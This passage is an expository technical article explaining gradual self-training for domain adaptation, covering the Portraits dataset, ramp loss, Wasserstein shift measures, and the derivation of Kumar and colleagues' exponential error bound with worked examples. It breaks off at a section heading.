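# How error accumulates in gradual self-training across a chain of shifting domains

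## Gradual self-training and how shift between domains is measured

Gradual self-training is a machine-learning method for keeping a classifier accurate as its data change, without new human labels. A classifier sorts inputs into categories and learns to do so from labelled examples. Its accuracy tends to fall when later inputs no longer resemble those examples. This can happen as sensors age, as road conditions change in front of a self-driving car, or as the neural signals that a brain-machine interface reads shift within a day. Labelling new examples after every such change is often impractical, but unlabelled examples are usually easy to collect. Gradual self-training uses them in order. The current classifier labels a batch of slightly changed data, a new classifier trains on those labels, and the new classifier then labels the next batch. Every classifier after the first therefore trains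 on predicted labels, some of which are wrong. The theory of the method is about how inaccurate the last classifier can be.

### The Portraits dataset

The usual real-world test case is a set of American school photographs. Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015), in *A Century of Portraits*, collected scanned high-school yearbooks and kept 37,921 portraits, dated 1905 to 2013, in which the student faces the camera. Women make up 53.4% of them. The format hardly changes over the century, but the students' expressions and hairstyles do. Smiles grew rapidly wider between the 1900s and the 1950s, and women smiled more than men throughout. Women's hair went from the finger waves of the 1930s to the "winged" flips of the 1960s and the long hair of the 1970s, while men kept wearing suits. An automatic classifier assigned the gender labels and crowd workers settled the difficult cases, so the ground-truth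 labels probably contain a few mistakes.

Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020), in *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, ordered the photographs by year and trained a small neural network to tell women from men. They trained it on half of the first 2,000 images (1905 to 1935), with labels. Its error was 2% on other photographs from the same years and about 25% on the 2,000 photographs from 1969 to 1973. The learner may use the 14,000 photographs from the intervening years (1935 to 1969), but not their labels.

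The theory describes such data as a chain of domains, each a joint probability distribution over inputs and labels. Domain 0 is the source, which has labelled examples (the photographs up to 1935). Domain $T$ is the target, where the model needs to be accurate (the photographs from 1969 on). The domains between them are intermediate and have only unlabelled examples. Kumar and colleagues cut the 14,000 middle photographs into blocks of 2,000, which gives seven intermediate domains. Because the photographs change more or less continuously, the boundaries between domains are the experimenter's choice.

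### The algorithm

Suppose there are two categories, written $+1$ and $-1$. A classifier $h$ gives each input $x$ a score $h(x)$, and the sign of the score is the predicted label. The 0-1 error is the fraction of examples whose predicted label is wrong. Training normally uses a loss instead, which measures how poorly a score fits a label and can also penalise a correct prediction if its score is close to zero. Empirical risk minimisation chooses, from the classifiers the method allows, the one with the lowest average loss on the training examples.

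Gradual self-training applies that rule over and over:

1. Train a first classifier $h_0$ on the labelled source examples by empirical risk minimisation. This is the source model.
2. Take $n$ unlabelled examples from domain 1 and let $h_0$ label each of them. These labels are pseudo-labels. Only the sign of the score survives, so a hesitant guess counts as much as a confident one.
3. Train a new classifier $h_1$ on those $n$ examples, as if the pseudo-labels were true.
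4. Let $h_1$ label $n$ examples from domain 2, train $h_2$ on the result, and carry on until domain $T$ has produced $h_T$.

In symbols, with $\ell$ for the loss and $\mathcal{H}$ for the set of allowed classifiers, each step is

$$h_t = \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal{H}} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, \mathrm{sign}(h_{t-1}(x_i))\big),$$

where $x_1,\dots,x_n$ come from domain $t$. The formula contains no true label. The source labels drop out after $h_0$, and whatever $h_{t-1}$ knew reaches $h_t$ only through the pseudo-labels, mistakes included. (In their experiments Kumar and colleagues also discarded the 10% of examples on which the classifier was least confident at each step; their theorems assume that every example stays in.)

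The obvious alternatives to gradual self-training are to apply the unadapted source model to the target, or to skip the intermediate domains and self-train directly on the target. On Portraits, direct self-training raised accuracy only from 75% to 77%, while gradual self-training reached 84%.

For their theory Kumar and colleagues use a particular loss, the ramp loss. Write $m = y\,h(x)$ for the score multiplied by the true label $y$, so that $m$ is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The ramp loss is

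$$r(m) = \min\big(1,\ \max(0,\ 1-m)\big).$$

The ramp loss is 1 when the prediction is wrong, falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the margin $m$ rises from 0 to 1, and stays at 0 for larger $m$. A correct answer with $m = 1/3$, for example, has a loss of 2/3. The loss on an example never exceeds 1, however wrong the prediction is. Since every mistake has a loss of 1, the average ramp loss is never smaller than the 0-1 error, so any upper bound on the average ramp loss also bounds the error.

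Kumar and colleagues consider linear classifiers, $h(x) = w \cdot x + b$, and require the length of the weight vector $w$ to be at most some fixed number $R$. Without this limit, a classifier could multiply all its scores by a thousand, and the threshold of 1 would mean little. With it, moving an input by a distance $d$ changes its score by at most $Rd$, so an example with a score of 1 must lie at least $1/R$ away from the decision boundary (the set of inputs with score 0). The distance $1/R$ is called the margin. An example with zero ramp loss can move by any distance less than the margin and the old classifier will still label it correctly.

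### Where the 1/√n comes from

Every bound on gradual self-training contains a sampling term that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. This term arises because the learner trains on $n$ examples rather than the whole distribution, so it would be present even if the domains did not shift.

A fixed classifier's average loss on $n$ random examples differs from its expected loss by something like $1/\sqrt{n}$. Some examples are harder than average and some easier, so the deviations partly cancel and their sum grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, which is then divided by $n$ to get the average. For a loss between 0 and 1, the typical discrepancy is at most $1/(2\sqrt{n})$, or 5 percentage points with 100 examples and about 1.1 with 2,000. Halving it takes four times as much data.

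Training makes matters worse, because the learner does not fix its classifier beforehand. It picks the one that looks best on the sample, and the winner may owe part of its lead to luck. To cover this, the theory needs the sample averages to be close to the truth for all allowed classifiers at once. How much that costs depends on how flexible the set of classifiers is, and a standard measure of flexibility, Rademacher complexity, asks how well its members can fit labels assigned by coin flips. For linear classifiers with weights of length at most $R$, on inputs whose mean squared length is at most $B^2$, the answer is at most $BR/\sqrt{n}$. From this Kumar and colleagues obtain that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the classifier chosen on $n$ examples has a ramp loss within

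$$\frac{4BR + \sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

of the best one in the set. With $BR = 1$, $n = 2{,}000$ and 95% confidence this comes to about 0.15. That is a lot more than the 1.1 points for a single fixed classifier, and it is the price of a guarantee that has to hold whatever the distribution looks like.

The same inequality applies when the labels are pseudo-labels, but then it means that the new classifier fits the *pseudo-labels* nearly as well as any classifier could. More data improve this fit, but the error from wrong pseudo-labels would remain even with infinitely many examples.

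### Two small shifts that reverse every answer

Kumar and colleagues argue for gradual self-training using an example with two points per domain. Inputs lie in the plane, $R = 1$, and each category is a single point with probability $1/2$. The source model has $w = (0, 1)$ and $b = 0$, so its score is the second coordinate.

| Domain | Point with label +1 | Point with label −1 | Source model's score on the +1 point | Ramp loss | 0-1 error |
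| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (source) | (1, 1) | (−1, −1) | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | (1, 1/3) | (−1, −1/3) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0% |
| 2 (target) | (1, −1/3) | (−1, 1/3) | −1/3 | 1 | 100% |

Each point moves by 2/3 per step, which is less than the margin of 1, so the source model still labels every point correctly after one step, though narrowly. After two steps it mislabels every point.

Self-training directly on the target cannot repair this. The source model gives $(1, -1/3)$ the pseudo-label $-1$ and $(-1, 1/3)$ the pseudo-label $+1$, and both are wrong. The classifier $w = (-1, 0)$, $b = 0$ fits these labels with zero loss, so every minimiser also has zero loss and misclassifies both points. The learner cannot detect the error because it can only measure fit to the pseudo-labels. Repeating the procedure reproduces the same labels, and a larger sample would contain the same two points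 again.

Gradual self-training goes through domain 1 first. There the source model's pseudo-labels are right, but its scores are only ±1/3, so its ramp loss is 2/3 even against its own labels, and retraining can lower that loss by replacing the model. A classifier with zero loss on domain 1 must give $(1, 1/3)$ a score of at least 1, and $w = (1, 0)$ does so. Other classifiers do too, but they all put less weight on the second coordinate than the source model did, and the most tilted of them is $w = (0.8, 0.6)$. When the points move on to domain 2, $w = (1, 0)$ still scores 1 on the positive point, and the most tilted classifier scores $0.8 - 0.2 = 0.6$. The pseudo-labels in domain 2 are therefore all correct with any of these classifiers, and the final classifier makes no errors. This result does not depend on the particular coordinates, because each retraining restores the full margin and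 a shift smaller than the margin cannot move a point across the decision boundary.

The failure here depends on an arguably strange choice of source model. The widest-margin separator of the two source points weighs both coordinates equally and would still have classified correctly after both shifts (it scores about 0.47 on $(1, -1/3)$). However, Kumar and colleagues say that a simple extension of the example makes that classifier fail too, so better source training can postpone the failure but does not rule it out.

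Older theory helps little here. Importance weighting, a common approach, gives more weight to source examples that would be common in the target, which requires target inputs to occur in the source. In the example, no point occurs in two domains. Kumar and colleagues regard such non-overlapping domains as typical of high-dimensional data, which includes photographs of faces.

### Wasserstein distances

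In the example, every point moves equally far. In general, some points move a lot and others hardly at all, and the theory requires a single number for the whole shift. Both main lines of analysis use a Wasserstein distance, but they use different ones.

Imagine a distribution as a pile of sand, and a second distribution as the same amount of sand in another shape. A transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each place to each other place. The Wasserstein-infinity distance, $W_\infty$, looks at the longest trip that any grain makes and chooses the plan for which this longest trip is shortest. The Wasserstein-$p$ distance averages over all the grains instead. For a number $p \geq 1$,

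$$W_p(P, Q) = \Big(\inf_{\gamma} \int d(u,v)^p \, d\gamma(u,v)\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over the transport plans from $P$ to $Q$ and $d(u,v)$ is the distance from $u$ to $v$. With $p = 1$ this is the plain average trip. A larger $p$ gives long trips more weight, so $W_1 \leq W_2 \leq \dots \leq W_\infty$.

An example on a line shows how much these distances can differ. Suppose all the examples of a category are at $-1$, and in the next domain 99% of them are still there while 1% have moved to $+1$. The longest move has length 2, so $W_\infty = 2$. The average move is $0.01 \times 2$, so $W_1 = 0.02$, and $W_2 = \sqrt{0.01 \times 4} = 0.2$. If instead every example had moved by 0.02, all three distances would be 0.02. So $W_1$ does not distinguish a small movement of every example from a large movement of a few, while $W_\infty$ is a hundred times larger when a few examples move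 far.

Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, object to $W_\infty$ because a few outliers can make it arbitrarily large for two distributions that are nearly alike. The example above supports their objection. The 1% of points that move can add at most one percentage point to the error of any fixed classifier, yet with $R = 1$ a shift of 2 is far outside what the margin covers. However, the buffer argument requires that *no* example crosses the margin, and an average shift cannot guarantee that.

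An experiment by Kumar and colleagues also supports using $W_\infty$. They used images of handwritten digits, upright or nearly so in the source and rotated by 55 to 60 degrees in the target. They created the intermediate domains by replacing another 5% of the images with strongly rotated ones at each of 20 steps, rather than by rotating all the digits gradually. Each step is small in $W_1$, a twentieth of the distance between source and target, but large in $W_\infty$, because every image that changes jumps by about 55 degrees. Gradual self-training did essentially no better along this chain than self-training on the target directly, although it worked well when the digits were rotated gradually. Small average steps are evidently not enough for the method to work, even if they help in proving a bound.

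### Shift within a class and shift of inputs and labels together

The two analyses also differ in which distributions they compare, as *Gradual Domain Adaptation via Normalizing Flows* (Sagawa and Hino, 2022) explains. Kumar and colleagues treat each class separately. They compute $W_\infty$ between the inputs labelled $+1$ in one domain and those labelled $+1$ in the next, do the same for $-1$, and take the larger distance. The largest value this can take in any step of the chain is $s$. They also assume that the proportions of the two labels never change.

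Wang and colleagues compute $W_p$ between whole domains, treating each as a distribution over input-label pairs. In their proof, the distance between two pairs is the distance between their inputs plus the difference between their labels, so changing a label from $-1$ to $+1$ adds 2. The average of $W_p$ over the steps of the chain is $\Delta$, and the sum $T\Delta$ is the total shift, or the length of the path from source to target. In the example with two points per domain, both methods give 2/3 for each step because no label changes and every point moves equally far.

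The within-class and joint distances differ when the mix of labels changes. Suppose that women go from 50% to 55% of the photographs while the women's portraits and the men's portraits each keep looking the same. The within-class distance is then zero, and the assumption of fixed label proportions excludes this case. In the joint distance, 5% of the probability has to switch label, a distance of 2, so $W_1$ is at least $0.05 \times 2 = 0.1$. Kumar and colleagues found that the share of women in Portraits varies over the years, so their theorem does not strictly cover this dataset.

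Both definitions must involve the true labels, because a distance between inputs alone can miss a shift. If the two classes trade places from one domain to the next, the distribution of inputs stays the same and that distance is zero, yet every previously correct label is now wrong. No amount of unlabelled data would reveal the swap. The assumption of small shifts rules it out, but someone who has only unlabelled intermediate data cannot use it to verify the assumption or compute $s$ or $\Delta$.

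Notation is inconsistent across papers. The symbol ρ denotes the largest within-class shift in Kumar and colleagues, a property of the loss in Wang and colleagues, and the average shift in Sagawa and Hino. Using a separate symbol for each quantity avoids confusion.

| Symbol | Meaning | In Kumar and colleagues | In Wang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $T$ | number of self-training steps | $T$ | $T$ |
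| $n$ | unlabelled examples at each step | $n$ | $n$ |
| $e_0$ | loss of the source model on the source domain | $\alpha_0$ | $\varepsilon_0$ |
| $R$ | limit on how fast the score changes with the input | $R$ | $R$ |
| $s$ | largest shift in one step, $W_\infty$ within each class | $\rho$ | not used |
| $\Delta$ | average shift per step, $W_p$ over inputs and labels | not used | $\Delta$ |
| $\lambda$ | limit on how fast the loss changes with its arguments (its Lipschitz constant) | not used | $\rho$ |

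### Does the error multiply, add or disappear?

In the example with two points per domain, the source model started with zero loss, and gradual self-training kept the loss at zero. A real source model makes some errors, which become wrong pseudo-labels. The next classifier learns partly from those, and its own mistakes go into the next set of labels. How the error changes at each step determines how long the chain can be. Starting from an error of 2%, five steps that each double the error bring it to 64%, which is worse than guessing, while five steps that each add two percentage points bring it to 12%. If retraining removes the old mistakes, the length of the chain hardly matters.

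It isn't obvious which of these to expect, because dividing the same total shift into more steps makes each shift smaller but adds rounds of pseudo-labeling. In *Gradual Domain Adaptation*, He, Wang and colleagues (2023) write that the accumulated error grows with the number of domains, because pseudo-labels stand in for true ones, but that the effective amount of data also grows, roughly as $nT$. Kumar and colleagues proved a bound in which the error multiplies, and Wang and colleagues proved one in which it adds, under assumptions that only partly overlap.

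Error can accumulate wherever a model's own labels train its successor, because nothing in such a chain checks the labels against the truth. Engineers have begun to build these chains on purpose. In *Transfer learning via interpolating structures*, Dardeno, Hughes and colleagues (2026), who work on monitoring the condition of structures, pass pseudo-labels from a simplified bridge to a simplified aeroplane through a series of computer models of the shapes in between. They stress that the success of gradual self-training depends partly on how much shift builds up along the chain and how pseudo-label errors travel down it.

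## The margin assumption and the exponential error bound

The exponential error bound comes from a theorem about one step of self-training. Suppose a classifier $h$ has some ramp loss on one domain, $P$. It labels $n$ new examples from the next domain, $Q$, and a second classifier, $h'$, is trained on those labels. The theorem bounds the loss of $h'$ on $Q$, measured against the true labels, which the learner never sees. Applying the theorem once per step gives the bound for the whole chain.

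Write $L(h,P)$ for the average ramp loss of $h$ on $P$ with true labels, and $\alpha^*$ for the lowest average ramp loss that any allowed classifier achieves on $Q$. Kumar and colleagues prove (Theorem 3.2) that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$L(h',Q) \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-sR}\,L(h,P) \;+\; \alpha^* \;+\; \frac{4BR+\sqrt{2\log(2/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The last term is the error from finite sampling. The loss $\alpha^*$ would remain even with true labels and unlimited data. Earlier mistakes affect the bound only through the first term, which multiplies the old loss by the growth factor $\beta = 2/(1-sR)$.

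### What the theorem assumes

Every domain must have some allowed classifier with a low ramp loss. This classifier can differ between domains, so the same input may have one label early in the chain and the other label later. Much of the older theory rules this out by assuming covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the rule linking inputs to labels stays fixed.

A low ramp loss is a stronger requirement than a low error, and retraining can fail badly without it. Take $R = 1$ and inputs on a line, with half the examples positive at $1$ and half negative at $-1$. Suppose the two classes move to $0.1$ and $-0.1$ in the next domain. The source model $w = 1$, $b = 0$ still labels everything correctly, but the classes are now only 0.2 apart, and no classifier with $R = 1$ can give both a large margin. Classifying both correctly gives a ramp loss of at least 0.9, while assigning every example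 to one class can reduce it to 0.5. Retraining therefore produces a classifier that is wrong half the time, even though every pseudo-label was correct. In the theorem's terms, $L(h,P) = 0$ and $\alpha^* = 0.5$, so the bound is 0.5, which equals the retrained classifier's loss.

The shift $s$ must also be smaller than the margin $1/R$. Direct self-training failed in the earlier example with two points per domain, where it was a single step of length $4/3$ with a margin of 1. The bound gets worse well before $s$ reaches the margin, with $\beta$ rising from 2.7 at $sR = 0.25$ to 4 at 0.5, 8 at 0.75 and 20 at 0.9.

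A small $R$ widens the margin, but it also makes a score of 1 harder to reach, which raises $\alpha^*$. Suppose the closest examples of opposite classes are a distance $g$ apart. A classifier with zero ramp loss must go from a score of $-1$ to $+1$ across that gap, so $R$ must be at least $2/g$ and the margin is at most $g/2$. For perfectly separable classes, the theorem therefore covers only steps shorter than half the gap between the classes. With $R = 10$, a classifier could separate the points at $\pm 0.1$ with zero loss, but the step that brought them there would be nine times the margin.

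The proportions of the two labels must stay the same, because $s$ measures only movement within each class, not changes in their proportions. Suppose 1% of the examples in $P$ are positive and $h$ confidently assigns everything to the negative class. Its ramp loss is 0.01. If the next domain contains the same kinds of positives and negatives in equal numbers, then $s = 0$, and the formula would give a bound of 2% for well-separated classes and unlimited data. But every pseudo-label is negative, so the new classifier also labels everything negative, and its error is 50%.

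Small violations of these last two conditions do limited damage. Suppose that all but a share $\eta$ of the examples keep their label and move at most $s$. The proof below still works if one adds $\eta$ to the share of wrong pseudo-labels, which adds $2\eta$ to the final bound. Kumar and colleagues do not state this version, but it partly answers the complaint by Wang and colleagues about outliers. If 1% of the examples jump, the bound grows by two percentage points at that step, and later steps multiply those points like any other loss. In the digit experiment in which 5% of the images jumped at every step, each step at least doubles the previous bound and adds ten points, so the bound is vacuous by the fourth of the 20 steps. This is consistent with the method's failure in that experiment.

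The theorem assumes that the inputs have a mean squared length of at most $B^2$. Only the sampling term depends on this assumption, so the theorem would not need it with unlimited unlabelled data. The sampling argument also requires that the $n$ examples were not used to train $h$, because it treats the labelling rule as fixed before the sample is drawn.

Finally, the theorem assumes that training finds the classifier with the lowest ramp loss, which is a difficult optimisation problem. Kumar and colleagues write that the hinge loss (the ramp loss without its cap at 1) tends to work better in practice because it is easier to minimise. Their guarantee nevertheless depends on the ramp loss, the limit $R$ and hard pseudo-labels, and for each of these they give a counterexample in which the guarantee fails without it.

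### How many pseudo-labels can be wrong

The proof starts with the old model on the old domain. As before, let $m = y\,h(x)$, the score multiplied by the true label. An example with $m \le sR$ has a ramp loss of at least $1 - sR$. If a share $k$ of the examples in $P$ are like this, they contribute at least $k(1-sR)$ to the average loss on their own. Therefore

$$k \;\le\; \frac{L(h,P)}{1-sR}.$$

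With a loss of 0.02 and $sR = 0.5$, at most 4% of the examples can be on the wrong side of the boundary or within half a margin of it.

Now let the domain change from $P$ to $Q$. Each example keeps its class and moves at most $s$, so its score changes by at most $sR$. An example that had $m > sR$ is still on the correct side afterwards. Only the share $k$ can be on the wrong side, and because the label proportions are the same in both domains, this share carries over from $P$ to $Q$ without any adjustment. So the error of the old model on the new domain, which is also the share of wrong pseudo-labels, satisfies

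$$q = \mathrm{Err}(h,Q) \;\le\; \frac{L(h,P)}{1-sR}.$$

(A map that moves every point by no more than $s$ may not exist, so the formal proof allows $s + \epsilon$ and then lets $\epsilon$ shrink to zero.)

The worst case for this inequality is an old model that makes no mistakes. Suppose that 4% of the examples have a score just under half the full margin and the others all have the full margin. The ramp loss is then about 0.02 and the error is zero, but a shift of half the margin can carry all of the 4% across the boundary. An example that was already wrong would add a full unit of loss, rather than about half, and could still produce only one wrong pseudo-label. The theorem therefore needs a bound on the old model's ramp loss, because a bound on its error would not limit how many examples are close to the boundary.

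### Why the pseudo-label error counts twice

Let $h^*$ be the allowed classifier with loss $\alpha^*$ on $Q$. The learner isn't given $h^*$, but $h^*$ is one of the candidates it compares during training. Replacing the true labels with pseudo-labels changes a share $q$ of the labels. The ramp loss lies between 0 and 1, so the loss on each changed example can rise by at most 1, and $h^*$ has a loss of at most $\alpha^* + q$ against the pseudo-labels. This is Lemma A.3 in Kumar and colleagues.

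The new classifier $h'$ is the candidate that fits the pseudo-labels best on the sample. By the sampling inequality from the previous section (the paper's Lemma A.1), its loss against the pseudo-labels on the whole domain exceeds that of $h^*$ by at most the sampling term $c_n$, so this loss is at most $\alpha^* + q + c_n$.

What matters is the loss of $h'$ against the true labels. The two sets of labels still differ on a share $q$ of the examples, and each difference can still cost at most 1. Converting back therefore adds $q$ a second time:

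$$L(h',Q) \;\le\; \alpha^* + 2q + c_n \;\le\; \frac{2}{1-sR}\,L(h,P) + \alpha^* + c_n.$$

This completes the proof. The preprint states the inequality for $q$ (Lemma A.2) with the constant $2/(1-sR)$, but the derivation printed under it ends with $1/(1-sR)$. The theorem uses this bound twice, so the printed constant would lead to $4/(1-sR)$, twice what the theorem claims. The derived constant gives the claimed $2/(1-sR)$, so Theorem 3.2 is correct and only the statement of the lemma needs fixing.

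One might suspect that counting $q$ twice is an artefact of a crude proof, but the loss can really double in a single step, even if the domain does not shift. Kumar and colleagues construct a case on a line with $R = 1$, which in round numbers looks like this:

| Position | True label | Share of examples | Pseudo-label from the old model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −10 | −1 | 50% | −1 |
| 0 | +1 | 2% | −1 (wrong) |
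| 1 | +1 | 1.9% | +1 |
| 10 | +1 | 46.1% | +1 |

The old model has its boundary just to the right of 0. It mislabels the 2% of the data at position 0 and classifies everything else correctly with nearly the full margin, so its ramp loss is about 2%. In retraining, the groups at 0 and 1 have opposite pseudo-labels but are only 1 apart, and giving both their full margin would take a distance of 2. The best fit to the pseudo-labels therefore moves the boundary right to position 1 or beyond, which fits the wrong labels at 0 perfectly and incurs full loss on the correct labels of the smaller group at 1. The new classifier has a loss of 1.9% against the pseudo-labels, slightly better than the 2% of a classifier that gets all the true labels right, but its loss against the true labels is 3.9%.

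Here $\alpha^* = 0$ and $s = 0$, so the theorem allows a loss of about 4%. When there is no shift, the constant in the one-step bound cannot be smaller than 2.

### From one step to a chain

Let $e_t$ be the ramp loss of $h_t$ on domain $t$, so that $e_0$ is the loss of the source model. From here on, $\alpha^*$ is a level of loss that some classifier achieves in each of the domains. The theorem then gives, for every step,

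$$e_t \;\le\; \beta\, e_{t-1} + \alpha^* + c_n, \qquad c_n = \frac{4BR+\sqrt{2\log(2T/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

The logarithm contains an extra $T$ because any of the $T$ samples might be unrepresentative. If each step fails with probability at most $\delta/T$, the probability that any step fails is at most $\delta$. The extra $T$ increases the term only slightly. In the earlier calculation with $BR = 1$ and $n = 2{,}000$, going from one step to ten raises it from 0.150 to 0.167.

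Substituting each inequality into the next produces a geometric series:

$$e_T \;\le\; \beta^T e_0 + (\alpha^* + c_n)\,(1 + \beta + \dots + \beta^{T-1}) \;=\; \beta^T e_0 + (\alpha^* + c_n)\,\frac{\beta^T - 1}{\beta - 1}.$$

Since $\beta \ge 2$, the fraction at the end is smaller than $\beta^T$. If $e_0$ is at least $\alpha^*$, which one can always arrange by using a larger number for $e_0$, the right-hand side is at most $\beta^T(2e_0 + c_n)$. Replacing the 2 by $\beta$ gives the form in Corollary 3.3 of Kumar and colleagues:

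$$e_T \;\le\; \beta^{T+1}\left(e_0 + \frac{4BR+\sqrt{2\log(2T/\delta)}}{\sqrt{n}}\right).$$

The exponent is $T+1$ rather than $T$ because of these simplifications, and does not correspond to an additional round of training.

The series before simplification multiplies the loss of the source model by $\beta$ at all $T$ steps, the sampling error of the first step $T-1$ times, and the sampling error of the last step not at all, so an early error raises the bound far more than a late one of the same size. For a fixed total number of unlabelled examples and $\beta = 4$, the bound is smallest when each domain has about 2.5 times as many examples as the next.

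As an example, suppose every step is half a margin long, so $sR = 0.5$ and $\beta = 4$. Suppose also that the source model has a ramp loss of 0.1%, and assume unlimited unlabelled data for now. A ramp loss of 0.1% is generous, since the source model on Portraits had an error of 2%, and its ramp loss can't be lower than that.

| Steps | Bound from the series, $\alpha^* = 0$ | Bound from the series, $\alpha^* = 0.1\%$ | Simplified bound, $\beta^{T+1}e_0$ |
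| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.6% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 2.1% | 6.4% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 8.5% | 25.6% |
| 4 | 25.6% | 34.1% | 102.4% |
| 5 | 102.4% | 136.5% | 409.6% |

Ramp loss cannot exceed 100%, so an entry above 100% is vacuous. The simplified bound exceeds 100% one step earlier than the series, so the series is worth using when the actual numbers matter.

The bound is much worse with finite samples. With $BR = 1$, 2,000 examples per step, $\alpha^* = 0.1\%$ and 95% confidence, the series gives about 16% after one step, 80% after two and well over 100% after three. Nearly all of this comes from the sampling term, $c_n$. Reducing $c_n$ to the source loss of 0.1% would take roughly 50 million examples at every step.

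These numbers are poor forecasts of how gradual self-training performs in practice. On Portraits it improved the classifier with only 2,000 photographs per domain. The guarantee is more pessimistic because it must hold for every distribution that meets the conditions, including the least favourable one, in which the examples near the boundary are always in the worst place. The theorem is still informative for short chains with a good source model. The example with two points per domain rules out any bound below 100% for the unadapted source model and for direct self-training. The bound for gradual self-training is zero for a chain of any length if $e_0$, $\alpha^*$ and the sampling term are all zero, as they were in that example, where $\beta$ was 6.

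### Classifiers that are not linear

The preprint proves all this for linear classifiers. In the version that Kumar and colleagues published at the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), a classifier can be any function whose score changes by at most $R$ times the distance between two inputs:

$$|h(x) - h(x')| \;\le\; R\,\|x - x'\|.$$

Functions with this property are called $R$-Lipschitz. A linear classifier with a weight vector no longer than $R$ is one example.

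The extension to the larger family requires very little new argument. The bound on wrong pseudo-labels uses linearity only once, to ensure that a movement of at most $s$ changes the score by at most $sR$. For linear classifiers this follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and for the larger family it holds by definition. The argument that counts $q$ twice requires only a loss between 0 and 1, so it applies to classifiers of any shape.

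The formula $BR/\sqrt{n}$ for Rademacher complexity is specific to linear classifiers, so the ICML version replaces the condition on input length with the assumption that the complexity of the family is at most $B/\sqrt{n}$ in every domain. This new $B$ replaces the old product $BR$ in the sampling term, whose numerator becomes $4B + \sqrt{2\log(2T/\delta)}$. The growth factor $\beta$ is unchanged.

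This makes the condition of low ramp loss easier to satisfy. No straight line separates two classes when one surrounds the other, but a curved boundary can, so $\alpha^*$ may be close to zero for data on which every linear classifier fails. But $B$ is also larger, since a more flexible family can fit random labels better.

It also brings the theory closer to the neural networks in the experiments, but a gap remains. A network's Lipschitz constant can be as large as the product of the factors by which its layers stretch distances. With three layers that each stretch distances up to fivefold, $R$ can be as large as 125, which corresponds to a margin of 0.008. Kumar and colleagues regularised their networks with dropout, which switches off random units during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network. Neither technique fixes a value of $R$, so we cannot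 check whether $sR$ is below 1 in those experiments.

### The growth factor is at least 2 for any shift

When $s$ shrinks to zero, $\beta = 2/(1-sR)$ shrinks to 2 and no further. This has an odd consequence for anyone who hopes to help the method by adding intermediate domains. Suppose that the distance from source to target is $D$ and that $T$ equal steps cover it, so $s = D/T$. Then

$$\beta^T \;=\; 2^T \cdot \left(1 - \frac{DR}{T}\right)^{-T}.$$

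The second factor contains the whole effect of the shift, and it falls towards $e^{DR}$ as the steps get finer. For a distance of two margins, $DR = 2$, four steps make each factor 16 and the product 256. With 20 steps the second factor is only 8.2, but $2^{20}$ is about a million, so the product is 8.6 million. The smallest product, 216, comes from three steps, the fewest possible under the margin assumption. The exponential dependence on $T$ is therefore entirely due to counting the pseudo-label error twice at each step.

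Wang and colleagues' main criticism is that the bound suggests every additional intermediate domain makes the final classifier worse, while other researchers had found in experiments that a fairly large number of domains helps. They describe the bound as vacuous even for moderately large $T$.

If the domain never changes, the factor of $2^T$ is too pessimistic. Kumar and colleagues prove that repeated self-training on the same distribution, with unlimited unlabelled data, leaves a loss of at most $(T+1)e_0$. After ten steps, this bound is 11 times the initial loss, compared with $2^{11} = 2{,}048$ times in the general bound. The example with the 2% and 1.9% groups shows that one step can double the loss, but the next step cannot double it again.

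The proof of this also uses a second quantity, $U(h)$, the ramp loss of $h$ against its own predicted labels, which is roughly the share of examples close to its boundary. $U(h)$ never exceeds the loss against the true labels, so it starts at no more than $e_0$. Retraining on the same domain cannot increase it, because the new classifier fits the old classifier's labels at least as well as the old classifier did, and fits its own labels at least as well as those. One round of retraining also adds at most $U(h)$ to the loss against the true labels, however large that loss already is. On each example, the new classifier's loss against the true label is at most its loss against the pseudo-label plus the old classifier's loss against the true label. The first term averages at most $U(h)$, and the second averages to the old loss. Each round therefore adds at most $e_0$, so the loss grows at most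 linearly with the number of rounds.

This argument fails when the domain shifts. Between retrainings, examples that were safely classified can move towards the boundary, so $U$ can rise again and the next step can add new loss. Kumar and colleagues construct a chain in which the number of such examples keeps growing, and the error in that chain increases exponentially.

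## A worst case in which the error doubles

In Example 3.4 of Kumar and colleagues, the error grows exponentially along the chain. The examples lie on a number line, with $R = 1$ and therefore a margin of 1. Half of the data are negative examples, which stay at −10 throughout. The source model has $w = 1$ and $b = 0$, so an example's score is its position and the boundary is at 0. Nearly all the positives start at 1, where the source model gives them the full margin. The other positives, 1% of the data, start at −0.49, just left of the boundary, and have a loss of 1 each, so $e_0$ is 1%. (Kumar and colleagues put this group at −0.1, which does not quite work, for a reason given below.) Unlabelled data are unlimited, so there is no sampling error.

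The domains then change in pairs of steps. In the first step of each pair, a slice of the positives moves from 1 to 0.5, where the model still labels it correctly. In the second step, the same slice moves to −0.49 and joins the mislabelled group. No example moves more than 0.99 in a single step, which is within the margin. The first slice is 0.5% of the data, and each later slice is twice as large as the one before, until the positives run out.

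| Step | Mislabelled positives (the error) | Next slice to leave | Largest slice that retraining would not correct | Positives still at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 0.5% | 0.98% | 49% |
| 2 | 1.5% | 1% | 1.47% | 48.5% |
| 4 | 2.5% | 2% | 2.45% | 47.5% |
| 6 | 4.5% | 4% | 4.41% | 45.5% |
| 8 | 8.5% | 8% | 8.33% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 16.5% | 16% | 16.17% | 33.5% |
| 12 | 32.5% | 17.5% | – | 17.5% |
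| 14 | 50% | – | – | 0% |

The classifier with $w = 1$ and $b = 5$ has zero ramp loss in every domain, so $\alpha^* = 0$. Its boundary is at −5, in the wide gap between the negatives and everything else. The rule that links positions to labels never changes, so the example also satisfies the covariate-shift assumption of older theory.

### Why retraining leaves the boundary where it is

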